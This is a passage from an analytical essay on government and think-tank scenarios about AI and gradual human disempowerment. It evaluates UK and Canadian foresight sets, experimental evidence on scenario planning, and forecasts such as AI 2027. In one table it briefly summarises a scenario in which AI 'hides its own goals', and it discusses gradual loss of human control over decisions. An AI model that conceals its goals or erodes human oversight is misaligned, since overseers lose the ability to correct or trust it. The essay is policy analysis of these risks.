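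| Method | Workshops and morphological analysis, giving five scenarios | The same method with new evidence, giving five scenarios | Three variables with 30 combinations, from which the authors chose five |
| Main uncertainties | Capability, access, safety, use, geopolitics | Capability, access, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation | Speed of progress, controllability, number of leading developers |
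| Loss of human influence | A "wildcard", "possible, but not likely" by 2030 | An outcome in two scenarios and a remark in the outlook to 2040 | A named outcome of one scenario |

None of the three scenario sets makes loss of human influence one of its main uncertainties, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is a driver as well as an outcome. A scenario that treats it only as an outcome can show people losing influence but not the effects of that loss.

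Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, adds four scenarios in *Foresight on AI* (2026). It offers them as tools for questioning assumptions.

### Canada's warning about too much adoption

*AI National Security Scenarios* addresses gradual loss most directly of the three. It cites Kulveit and colleagues and lists "gradual human displacement in decision making" among six national and global risks. The risk appears in a scenario called "Precarious Precipice", in which AI in 2030 outperforms people at many computer tasks but is not yet AGI. A country that adopts too little AI falls behind its rivals economically and militarily, while one that adopts too much becomes vulnerable to failures in critical systems, and its people may gradually become irrelevant to economic and political decisions. Because rivals face the same choice, a country may be unable to hold back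 on its own.

That is a structural explanation in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because the risk would stay much the same if one government changed its mind. The report suggests that governments identify areas where they may need to limit AI, or thresholds such as the percentage of tasks automated, and agree on limits internationally. However, it doesn't propose a figure, and the same list of recommendations includes promoting widespread adoption of reliable AI and removing regulatory obstacles to it. Governments could therefore promote adoption for years before anyone defined the limit.

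In three of the five Canadian scenarios, superintelligence arrives by 2030. The authors deliberately favoured extreme scenarios because they thought governments were neglecting them. This is reasonable for a security workshop, but it leaves little room for slow change, since if people lost their influence in those three scenarios, they would lose it abruptly.

### Slow change in the UK's 2026 scenarios

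GO-Science's five scenarios all describe 2030, and each includes some slow change:

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI progress has slowed, and organisations give AI little autonomy | Many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance |
| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, but cheap downloadable models have spread, along with cyberattacks | Countries outside the US and Europe come to depend on Chinese AI |
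| Augmented Growth | AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, and the economy booms | Workers lose cognitive skills and struggle when AI fails |
| Transformation Economy | Equally capable AI replaces many office workers, and unemployment reaches recession levels | People overrule AI less often, labour-tax revenue falls and profits flow abroad |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and hides its own goals | People approve recommendations they struggle to understand, and many young people prefer AI companions to human friends |

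The Slow Burn scenario has the lowest possible scores for both capability and adoption, but young people still become dependent on AI companions. GO-Science treats this dependence as a loss of resilience and human contact and doesn't consider whether it affects anyone's political influence. Still, the scenario shows that officials can imagine a slow harm that needs no technical breakthrough.

The comparison between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy is more revealing. AI scores 3 out of 5 for capability in both, so capability alone can't explain why people keep more say in Augmented Growth. In that scenario, social, legal and practical considerations and a shortage of computing power keep people "in the loop", meaning they retain meaningful oversight or authority over AI's decisions. In Transformation Economy, economic pressure pushes them "out of the loop" for most cognitive tasks.

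But readers can't tell from a description of 2030 whether these two scenarios are alternative futures or two stages of the same one. GO-Science warns that as society adapts to AI after 2030, the reasons for keeping people in the loop in Augmented Growth may stop applying to more and more occupations. Workers in that scenario are already losing their skills. Augmented Growth is the most hopeful of the five scenarios, but it could turn out to be an early stage of gradual disempowerment.

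GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario is the closest to the tax-base case. People still approve high-level strategic decisions, but they "override AI less and less, gradually eroding human influence over decision-making". In the tax-base case, the invented state taxes the profits and stays rich. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, much of the profit leaves the UK, and the treasury has to pay for more welfare with less revenue from labour taxes. Access to the best AI can also depend on geopolitical alignment, which may limit what the government can do. Citizens could lose influence this way even if they kept full control of their government, because the government would control less.

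In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI systems are mostly safe, scoring 4 out of 5 for security, so the loss of human power doesn't depend on a technical failure. In the scenario's outlook to 2040, GO-Science writes that "humans will likely become increasingly disempowered" even if the systems remain secure. Few official documents state the gradual disempowerment argument so plainly. Yet the sentence comes at the end of a paragraph about sudden breakthroughs, and none of the report's seven key findings repeats it. The earlier passage on how people override AI less often is under the heading of labour displacement, which makes it look like mainly a jobs issue.

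An appendix mentions the gradual outsourcing of decisions as one way people could lose control of AI. It also describes work by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, which examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools and rated how much autonomy each allowed. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces for finance increasingly let AI take actions such as transferring assets and trading, rather than only read data. Officials could already track this trend by counting such interfaces regularly, as a signpost for delegation, though the count wouldn't show how often anyone uses them.

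### Why capability, security and jobs dominate

GO-Science's uncertainties don't explicitly focus on societal impacts, so it suggests that users develop topics such as loneliness, inequality, job quality and engagement in education themselves. The list doesn't include citizens' influence over the state.

One likely reason is the short horizon. June 2026 to 2030 is about four years, even shorter than the five-year horizon of Saeri and colleagues' survey. In the tax-base case, a four-year scenario would end just as the government had to start its six-year reform. The outlook to 2040 covers a more useful period, but it gives each scenario only a few short paragraphs, and GO-Science cautions that outcomes are much more uncertain that far ahead.

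The intended users matter too. Thirteen departments and agencies contributed to the UK workshops, and GO-Science tells users to ask first how they would meet their own objectives in each scenario. The Ministry of Defence can use a scenario about cyberattacks, and the Treasury can use one about unemployment. No department is responsible for citizens' ability to change what the state does, and each could meet all its objectives while that ability declined.

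Official foresight also has to be usable by ministers of any party. Civil servants would probably find it harder to publish a scenario in which ministers might stop listening to voters once the state no longer needs voters' wages than an uncomfortable but familiar forecast of job losses, because the scenario questions the motives of the people who commission the work. GO-Science doesn't give this as a reason. Neutrality also can't be the whole explanation, because CFG, a think tank with no ministers to serve, left the way a country governs itself out of its nine core parameters too.

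GO-Science declines to estimate how likely any scenario is, which is also the IPCC's position in the old dispute over whether scenarios should have probabilities. For slow change, this means readers can't tell whether the sentence about disempowerment describes something GO-Science expects or a remote possibility it felt obliged to mention.

### Leaving the government out

Both UK sets exclude new policies by the UK government. This is reasonable, because a department needs a baseline without a policy to judge what the policy would achieve. But the Government Office for Science conceded in the first set that it is "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030, so, strictly, none of the five worlds is plausible as a whole. In Transformation Economy, people lose influence because nobody in the UK government has tried to stop it. The scenario is therefore no evidence about whether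 they would lose it despite a response, which is what Jedlička and the defenders of the gradual argument disagree about.

The exclusion is also inconsistent. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, have set shared safety standards for AI. The UK could hardly have taken part without a policy decision. Public services have been transformed in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, presumably by the government that runs them. The government in these scenarios uses AI and, in one, loses tax revenue, but GO-Science says almost nothing about how the government's decision-making changes.

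This makes it harder to test policies against a slow loss of influence. Suppose officials want to know whether a legal right to a human decision would hold up in Transformation Economy. The law could work well if the benefit office still has 1,000 experienced case officers, but if most of them have left, nobody can fulfil the right. The scenario is consistent with both situations, so whether the policy passes could depend on which one each official assumes.

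One solution is to leave the government's policies blank, since users want to test those, but describe its condition, including its staff's skills, who funds it, and whether it could replace its AI suppliers. Users need to know these things to judge whether any policy would work. GO-Science could write two versions of Transformation Economy that differ only in these respects, which would add one scenario to the set.

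### What had changed by 2026

The first set of UK scenarios looked seven years ahead and was revised after less than three, which gives a partial check on how well scenarios with that horizon hold up. The Government Office for Science had prepared them quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and warned that parts might soon become dated.

"AI Disappoints", the scenario with the slowest progress, became outdated the fastest. In it, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and usually need close human oversight. GO-Science reports that by February 2026 leading models could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours, with a success rate of about 50%, up from 4 minutes in March 2024. It also cites a longer-run trend in which the length of such tasks doubles about every seven months, a rate that would have raised 4 minutes to only about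 40 minutes over the same period. GO-Science replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn", in which AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

That is evidence against only the lower limit of the 2023 range. The faster scenarios could still happen, since 2030 hasn't arrived. The two sets' scores also can't be compared directly, because GO-Science measures the new scores relative to the present. For example, when "AI Wild West" became "Open Frontier", its capability score fell from 3 to 1, although the AI in the newer scenario is more advanced.

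Some revisions corrected the reasoning and had little to do with new technology. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" originally scored only 3 for use, which a critic could have challenged in 2023 because widespread job losses require most firms to adopt AI. Its successor, "Transformation Economy", scores 5.

The first set also listed turning points for 2025 in each scenario. In AI Wild West, companies in authoritarian states begin selling capable AI worldwide at competitive prices. In January 2025, three months before the UK published the scenario, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. This is a good match, but the turning points were spread across five different scenarios, so one match is weak evidence of foresight.

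GO-Science also changed how it treated slow social change. In the first set, such change appears mainly in two wildcards, radical possibilities that the office considered unlikely by 2030. In "Social dilution", AI meets people's social needs and they cooperate less with each other. In "Technocratic societies", states rely on AI so heavily that people worry they have become beholden to technology companies. By 2026 GO-Science had put similar developments into the main scenarios, with young people depending on AI companions in Slow Burn and the UK depending on American companies in Transformation Economy. This suggests that officials had come to take slow change more seriously, though including a development in a scenario doesn't mean they considered it likely.

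The list of five uncertainties lasted better than the assumptions about technology. When GO-Science reviewed the list, it kept all five with small changes. This is weaker evidence than an outside assessment would be, because GO-Science was reviewing its own work.

A seven-year horizon was therefore too long for officials to set a lower limit on what AI could do, and too short to show much of a slow loss of influence. In the tax-base case, labour taxes still supply 46% of revenue after seven years. A government could address both problems by updating its assumptions about AI every year or two while keeping a horizon of about twenty years for institutions.

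### Evidence that scenarios change decisions

GO-Science writes that departments have used the first set of scenarios widely to test policies and that it is in regular demand. This is good evidence that officials find the scenarios interesting, but GO-Science produces them itself and doesn't identify a policy that anyone changed. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes how departments could use the second set. It also gives no example of a changed decision, but it appeared only about three weeks after those scenarios, which was too early to expect one.

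The most detailed case comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. Its team assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question was how the health system would deploy and govern AI. The team took the three scenarios with the most capable AI, extended them further into the future, and examined the effects on patients, staff, care and equity. It then refined the scenarios using interviews with clinicians, regulators, AI developers and others. One uncertainty was whether adopting AI would build the UK's own capability or create the slow structural risk of locking the country into a supplier's platform.

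This shows that a department can adapt general scenarios to its own work. The stated aim was to test current strategies and find actions that would work in several futures, but the case study doesn't name a strategy that failed, an action the department chose or a decision it reversed.

The evidence from Canada is indirect. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, asked four experts about the national AI strategy of June 2026, which the network describes as silent on security and military considerations. In the English edition of the network's forum, one expert cites the Ottawa workshop as a reason for governments to prepare, so the exercise has at least entered the debate. That expert may be Matthew da Mota, a forum contributor who co-wrote the workshop report. Eom (2026), in *AI for All, Security for Whom?*, finds plenty of security language in the strategy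 but considers it essentially an industrial policy, with billions of dollars for computing power, talent and Canadian companies.

On either reading, the strategy shows little sign of the workshop's main advice, which was to prepare for the security risks of very advanced AI within five years. This is only weak evidence that the workshop had no effect, because governments don't put all their security planning in a public strategy.

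Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Before a scenario exercise, each department could write down its current plan and the reasons for it. Afterwards, it could record which scenario the plan failed in and what it intended to change. A year later, someone outside the department could check whether the change had happened. The department might have changed its plan anyway, so it would help to compare it with similar departments that hadn't yet done the exercise.

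## How to judge scenarios that may never be settled

Even if a scenario exercise leads a department to change its plan, the new plan may be no better. Researchers who study these exercises can't wait decades to see whose decisions turned out well, so they have mostly measured what they could observe right away, such as how confident people were and whether they changed their minds.

### Experiments on scenario exercises

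The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported some of the least encouraging results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book about a forecasting project that ran for almost 20 years. Experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). In separate tests, experts worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Breaking broad outcomes into specific stories made each outcome seem more likely, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

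This happened most with "foxes", experts who are open-minded and criticise their own views. According to LeCompte's review, *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes consistently forecast better than "hedgehogs", who stick rigidly to a doctrine. Open-mindedness seems to help people forecast, but it also makes them easier to sway with a series of good stories.

Suppose an official in the tax-base case estimates a 25% chance that citizens lose their leverage by 2050. She then divides the loss by main cause into four possibilities and assigns them 12%, 10%, 9% and 11%, but leaves the chance that citizens keep their leverage at 75%. Her estimates now total 117%. Scaling them down to 100% removes the contradiction but leaves a 36% chance of loss. The increase from 25% may reflect causes she had overlooked, or only the extra time she spent thinking about loss. She could learn more by breaking down the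 ways citizens might keep their leverage in the same detail.

Paul Schoemaker argued in 1993 that this weakness could be useful. In his experiments, MBA students gave ranges around their forecasts of figures such as profit margins and market share. The ranges widened after the students used scenarios, which suggests that they had become less sure of their forecasts. He attributed this to scenarios using one bias, people's readiness to believe detailed stories, to counteract another, overconfidence.

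Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast matters such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group or because his students knew their topics better. Kuhn and Sniezek's result is the more worrying one for scenarios about gradual disempowerment, since their questions were also about society and covered decades.

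In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains instead of losses. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the second result may only mean that they felt better about them.

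### A test on working experts

Phadnis and colleagues found earlier experiments only on students, so they ran three one-day workshops with experts at American transport agencies. The experts, including company owners, transport executives and government planners, judged investments such as ports, railways and highways over a 30-year horizon. Each was randomly assigned one of three or four scenarios. In the first two workshops, the experts gave their recommendations and their confidence before seeing any scenario, again after studying the one they were assigned, and again after hearing how the investments did in every scenario.

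Using several scenarios changed many judgments but not overall confidence. At an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgments, while their average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a state transport department, they changed 189 of 343, again with no clear shift in confidence.

The direction of change depended on the scenario. At the port, after experts had studied only one scenario, 39 of the 62 changed judgments about investments useful in that scenario became more favourable. Of the 70 changed judgments about investments that would be wasteful in it, 48 became less favourable. This evidence is weakened because the same experts had voted on which investments were useful, so someone who had come to like a rail line could both vote it useful and recommend it.

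In both workshops, experts changed about 36% of the judgments they had held with the highest confidence, compared with over 70% of the others. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because someone who is already certain can't become more so. If the rest is real, scenarios will have the least effect on committed believers and sceptics.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of choices that committed to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%. This modestly supports using scenarios to prepare adaptive policies. But none of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The experts also used the scenarios only once, and nobody held them accountable for their advice.

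These results are only partly relevant to social change over decades. Planners broadly agree on what a port is for, but officials judging a policy to protect citizens' leverage would first have to agree on what leverage is. None of these experiments on students or working experts tested whether forecasts became more accurate, so they give officials no reason to raise or lower an estimate of gradual disempowerment after a workshop. They do support using several scenarios to compare policies, since a single scenario can skew officials' judgment towards it.

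It is also unclear how long the effects of scenario projects last. In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright found limited confirmation that such projects bring society lasting benefits. They cite a review of 23 projects in which communities helped develop scenarios. The reviewers found evidence in only two of the projects of effects more than a year after completion.

Cairns and Wright even doubt the long-term benefits of the Mont Fleur scenarios, a widely praised exercise about South Africa after apartheid, because the country later fell in international rankings of corruption and happiness. The rankings are poor evidence, since nobody knows how South Africa would have done without the scenarios. Cairns and Wright argue more convincingly that people whose interests a project threatens may support it in public and work against it in private. In the tax-base case, AI companies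 could sponsor a workshop on citizens' leverage and then lobby against the law it recommended.

### Eight tests for a scenario

If nobody can check how a scenario ends, readers can still check how its authors built it. The scenario literature suggests at least eight criteria, and each can serve as a practical test:

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Take two claims about the same year and ask whether both could be true |
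| Traceable causes | Pick a turning point and find out who acted and why they didn't do something else |
| Distinctive claims | Find a claim that someone who expects a rival future would deny |
| Dated signs | Find something that people should be able to observe within five years |
| Coverage | Name a serious rival future and check whether the authors' set includes it |
| Open assumptions | List what the ending depends on and check whether the authors said so |
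| Reproducibility | Give another team the same evidence and method, and compare the results |
| Difference to a decision | Name a choice that someone would make differently after reading it |

The claims that distinguish one scenario from another are easy to overlook. A correct prediction can't favour either side of a dispute if both sides expected it. For example, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about whether benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI.

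Few teams meet the standard of reproducibility. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduate students. Showing them real but one-sided views of the business environment could dramatically change the scenarios they developed. Two teams using the same method might therefore produce different scenarios because they read different briefing papers. CFG doesn't claim that its method is universally replicable, but it records how it combined formal tools with its own judgment. That record at least lets other teams see where they would have chosen differently.

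### When the criteria conflict

A scenario can't do equally well on all eight tests, because improving it on one often makes it worse on another. The most serious conflict is between vividness and honesty about likelihood. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that scenarios may need to be highly elaborate to influence experienced executives. Detail also gives readers causes to trace and dates to check. But by the conjunction rule, each added detail makes the story less likely, even though it also makes the story more convincing.

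*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that anyone who writes a whole story will get many things wrong. He still finds it useful, because a possibility he had dismissed sometimes makes sense at every step once he writes it down, and one he had expected sometimes has plot holes he can't fix. This is a good reason to write detailed scenarios, but a weaker reason to show them to a minister, who sees the finished plot without having worked through the alternatives. Printing a probability for the ending next to the story would help.

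Covering many futures makes it harder to trace the causes in each one, since nobody can explain every turning point in 200 futures. Writers who have to give dated signs may also be tempted to add strikes and scandals to a process that may contain few of either. And a writer who wants to change a decision has a reason to make the ending worse than the evidence supports.

### Three cases compared

The same tests give quite different results for Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, the UK's "Transformation Economy" scenario and *AI 2027*:

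| Criterion | Gradual disempowerment paper | Transformation Economy | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | **Good.** People could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time. | **Partial.** AI has transformed public services, yet the scenario leaves out new government policies. | **Good.** Each period starts from the results of the one before. |
| Traceable causes | **Partial.** It explains why institutions would need people less, but not why people would fail to resist while they still could. | **Partial.** Economic pressure removes people from decisions, but it is unclear who gives in to it and why. | **Good.** Companies and governments make particular choices for stated reasons. |
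| Distinctive claims | **Partial.** Sceptics deny that governments will neglect citizens they don't need, but the paper sets no agreed measure of neglect. | **Poor.** It could be a rival to Augmented Growth or a later stage of it. | **Partial.** Sceptics reject its account of 2027, but could accept much of its account of 2025. |
| Dated signs | **Poor.** It gives no dates by which particular losses should be visible. | **Partial.** It describes 2030 and sketches 2040, but doesn't date the point at which people can no longer overrule AI. | **Good.** It gives figures and events for short periods, many of which people can check. |
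| Coverage | **Poor.** It argues for one direction of change. | **Partial.** Four other scenarios accompany it, but citizens' influence isn't one of the main uncertainties. | **Poor.** Both endings follow from a rapid race to superhuman AI. |
| Open assumptions | **Good.** It states that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, so critics can dispute this directly. | **Good.** GO-Science publishes the scores and explains which policies it excluded. | **Good.** The authors published their supporting research and later acknowledged an error in one graph. |
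| Reproducibility | **Poor.** It makes an argument and has no procedure for another team to repeat. | **Partial.** Another team could reuse the scales but might choose different scenarios. | **Poor.** Another team would probably invent different turning points. |
| Difference to a decision | **Partial.** It gives governments a reason to act early, but no trigger. | **Partial.** Departments can test policies against it, but GO-Science doesn't name one that changed. | **Partial.** The authors wanted to predict events, so readers have to work out what to do. |

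*AI 2027* gets the most good marks, but it isn't necessarily the best guide to gradual disempowerment. It describes a race lasting a few years, and it is easier to supply dates and decision-makers for a race than for a slow decline. Kokotajlo and colleagues also recognised that they had covered only some of the possible scenarios, and planned to award prizes for the best alternatives.

Others could fix several of the paper's weaknesses without changing its argument, for example by publishing dated forecasting questions or backcasts like those for the tax-base case. It is a bigger problem that none of the three gets a good mark for distinctive claims, because without them later evidence can't favour a scenario over its rivals, however good the rest of the work is.

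The marks are judgments, and some are easy to dispute. For example, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't use one kind of power to restore another when they are losing every kind at once. A reader who thinks this argument adequately answers the question of resistance would raise the paper's mark for causes to "good".

### A story that people could check

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that described one possible future year by year. He later used much the same method for *AI 2027*. The essay is one of the few detailed AI narratives whose dates have mostly passed.

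*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) lists 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and grades them:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The page's totals for the last two columns are each one too low.) Over half the predictions were fully correct, which is impressive for a story that Kokotajlo never presented as a list of forecasts, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The evaluator spent only about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

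Kokotajlo's best predictions were about what AI developers would do next. He expected text-predicting models to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then to act as agents. He thought the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which was close. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "he got it all right" before listing exceptions. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors wrote that, so the outside evaluation deserves more weight.

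His worst predictions were mostly about society. He expected a surge in AI propaganda, and an internet so divided by 2026 that ideological groups would use separate technology. He told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda, and that the internet hadn't divided nearly as much as he predicted. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it continued.

Nardo (2026) concludes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical forecasts held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, which predicted that China would centralise its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

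Some of Kokotajlo's social and political predictions were at least partly right. He foresaw American restrictions on chip exports to China, though he put them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He also expected companies to shape what chatbots say about their own feelings, but he underestimated how many people would use chatbots. The evaluator concluded that technical predictions did better after skimming the list, without counting. Still, the largest misses were social, and there are good reasons to expect this.

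One reason is that Kokotajlo could base technical predictions on measured trends, such as the growth of training runs, whereas nobody has comparable data for trust or political influence. The social trends he extended also depended on choices that people could reverse. In 2021 he thought many technology companies were using moderation to favour the left, and he expected them to do so more effectively with AI. Instead, as he sees it, this became unfashionable and some companies changed sides.

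Social predictions are also hard to check. Anyone can look up when a company released an agent, but the people who know how well political bots work rarely publish the results. Kokotajlo told Collier that the effect of bots might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising it, or so small that it hardly matters. Since five years weren't enough to settle this claim about propaganda, a claim about citizens' leverage may still be unsettled after twenty.

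A prediction can be correct about an outcome but wrong about its cause. Kokotajlo was right that useful agents would appear in 2025, but he thought developers would create them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Instead, developers mostly used coding, mathematics and web-research tasks. The date may be all that matters to someone planning a budget, but the cause matters more to someone trying to prevent an outcome, because a policy that targets the wrong cause won't prevent it.

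The essay's horizon is also much shorter than most slow risks require. The evaluator gives it an average score of 1.43 out of 2 for correctness, though the counts in the table imply 1.34. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov scored 0.82 in a similar exercise, but his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average, so the evaluator considers the comparison somewhat unfair. A forecast of gradual disempowerment has a horizon closer to Asimov's.

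Finally, people are more likely to remember and grade an essay that came true. Other writers presumably published scenarios in 2021 that nobody has looked at since. A fair test would collect all such scenarios from one year, grade them by the same rules, and score technical and social claims separately. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting, and grading old scenarios would be an easy way to get more.

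### Warnings that change what happens

A prediction about society can change what people do. This effect, called reflexivity, can make a prediction come true, as when a false rumour that a sound bank is failing ruins the bank. It can also make a warning look mistaken because people heeded it.

A simple invented model shows how this complicates judging a forecaster. Suppose that without any warning, citizens in the tax-base case would have a 60% chance of losing their leverage, and that a published forecast prompts people to act:

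real risk = 60% − 0.5 × published risk

Suppose that if forecasters publish a risk of 60%, people do enough to cut it to 30%, and if they publish 40%, people cut it to exactly 40%. The 40% forecast is more accurate, but the 60% forecast prevents more harm. Forecasters who care mainly about prevention therefore have a reason to exaggerate, though exaggerating would stop working once people noticed and ignored their forecasts.

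Now suppose that bleak forecasts persuade citizens to give up:

real risk = 10% + 0.8 × published risk

Suppose that publishing a forecast of a risk persuades some people to give up on preventing it, which raises the risk. If publishing 20% leads to a real risk of 26%, and publishing 80% leads to a real risk of 74%, both forecasts would look roughly right, even though the risk would have been only 10% if nobody had been persuaded to give up. A good track record is then weak evidence that forecasters understood the original situation.

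Stories about AI could become self-fulfilling in several ways. If American and Chinese officials keep reading that the other side will race to build superhuman AI, each side has more reason to race. If workers keep hearing that automation has made strikes pointless, fewer will strike while striking could still help. Another route is specific to AI, because developers train models on text from the internet. Kokotajlo told Collier that users sought out chatbots' opinions about themselves and posted them online, and that these posts entered the training data and reinforced the pattern. He says he didn't foresee that loop.

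People can still discuss slow risks. Gloomy forecasts can make people give up, and they do the most damage when they describe the loss as inevitable. Writers can reduce this effect by describing what citizens could still do and when, as the "last reversible point" column in a backcast does.

### Telling a good warning from a false alarm

When a feared loss doesn't happen, evidence about the mechanism can help show whether the warning worked or was a false alarm. In the 1970s, chemists worked out how chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the use of these chemicals, the amount in the atmosphere later fell, and the ozone layer slowly began to recover. The warning had identified a cause, and reducing that cause had the expected effect.

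The millennium bug, a fault in computers that stored years as two digits, is a harder case. Programmers repaired a great deal of software before 2000, and few serious failures followed. But some countries that spent much less on repairs also had few problems. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries benefited from software that others had repaired.

Both cases suggest comparing places that heeded a warning with places that didn't. Suppose labour taxes fall below 40% of revenue in twenty states, ten of which had given citizens a legal right to a human decision. If governments keep 70% of their promised spending changes in those ten and 40% in the rest, the difference supports the warning. If they keep 70% in both groups, the law probably wasn't what protected citizens, and the claim that governments neglect people who don't fund them looks weaker.

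States that pass such laws may already have had stronger courts, so researchers should compare how each group changed from its own starting point. A government could run a small but more reliable test by randomly choosing which benefit offices keep their case officers, then checking at which offices claimants can still get a wrong ruling overturned. This would test only one step in the argument, but it could give an answer within a few years.

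Authors can make such comparisons easier by publishing two forecasts from the start, one for a world that ignores the warning and one for a world that acts on it, and by stating which actions would count. If governments took none of those actions and citizens still kept their leverage, the authors couldn't say that the warning had worked. Sceptics should likewise state what would change their minds, such as several states in which voters elect three governments in a row to change the budget and get the same budget each time.
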